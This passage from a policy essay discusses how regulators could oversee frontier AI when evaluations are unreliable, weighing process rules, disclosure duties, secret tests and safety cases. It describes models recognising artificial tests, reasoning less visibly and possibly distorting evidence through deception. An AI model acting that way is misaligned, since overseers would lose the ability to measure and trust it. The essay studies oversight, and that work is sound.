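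Researchers have several partial remedies. They can make tests from records of real use, look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test, or, as Højmark and colleagues do, change its beliefs through training so that the test itself contains no clue about what the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues are unsure how long their method will work, because a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs. Any legal test based on these methods would need a date by which the regulator must check that it still works.

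### Regulating without a fixed metric

Most of these difficulties arise when a model's legality depends on a number. A regulator could still use the measurements as evidence while basing the legal duty on something else.

One option is to regulate how developers train models. A rule could forbid them from penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning, and require them to keep training records and report any large drop in monitorability. This would target the kind of pressure seen in Google's run and place the duty on people, who can be held responsible for how they train a model even if nobody can measure the model's aims.

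Process rules also depend on definitions. If a developer penalises only a model's final answers, the pressure can still affect its reasoning, because the same network produces both. A ban that included such indirect effects would cover most reinforcement learning, but a narrower one would allow some of the harm it was meant to prevent. A ban on deliberate penalties would not cover a developer that applied one by mistake, while a ban on all penalties would punish a company that found its own mistake and published it. A process rule also would not stop models from getting better at unwritten reasoning as their general abilities improve.

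Disclosure duties avoid some of these problems. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) calls on all leading companies to follow OpenAI in publishing how their models' ability to reason without writing changes as the underlying models improve. Voluntary disclosure may not be enough. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text, and that the company's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. A duty to publish would at least make such disputes easier to settle, provided companies measured the same thing.

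Secret tests would make it harder for developers to train models on the exact questions. Secrecy would do less to stop a model from recognising that a situation is artificial, because the model can do this without having seen the situation before. The questions are also hard to keep secret if the tests run on the developer's own computers, where staff can read them. Officials could use new questions each time, but then they couldn't compare this year's model with last year's. A company that fails could reasonably ask to see the test, and a court might agree.

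A third approach is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear and railway regulators have long relied on safety cases. The regulator asks each developer to explain which harms are possible, what prevents them and what would show that the explanation was wrong, rather than setting one number for everyone. This suits an industry with few companies and rapidly changing methods, where standards also work better than rules on Kaplow's account.

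Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) is an early example of such an argument. It claims that the company's models had weak deception abilities on complex tasks and lacked consistent dangerous goals, and it examines specific ways they could still cause a catastrophe. It discusses more than once whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence, and states that Anthropic lacked high confidence that its tests had drawn out the models' full abilities. A reviewer needs that warning, which a pass mark alone would not convey.

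But safety cases also depend on these measurements. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, so those cases weaken when readable reasoning becomes less reliable. Someone then has to decide how weak they can get before the company must stop. If the regulator sets a figure in advance, developers again have a number to target. If it decides case by case, the result depends on reviewers understanding the evidence about as well as the company that wrote it, and NIST's staff could not do that with Dual EC. AISI warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work.

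*Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) argues that progress in AI capabilities must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI systems. As a legal standard, this would let a regulator act on a loss of oversight that no current test measures. But a developer planning its next model would still need to know how much loss was too much, which cannot yet be reliably determined from the available measurements.
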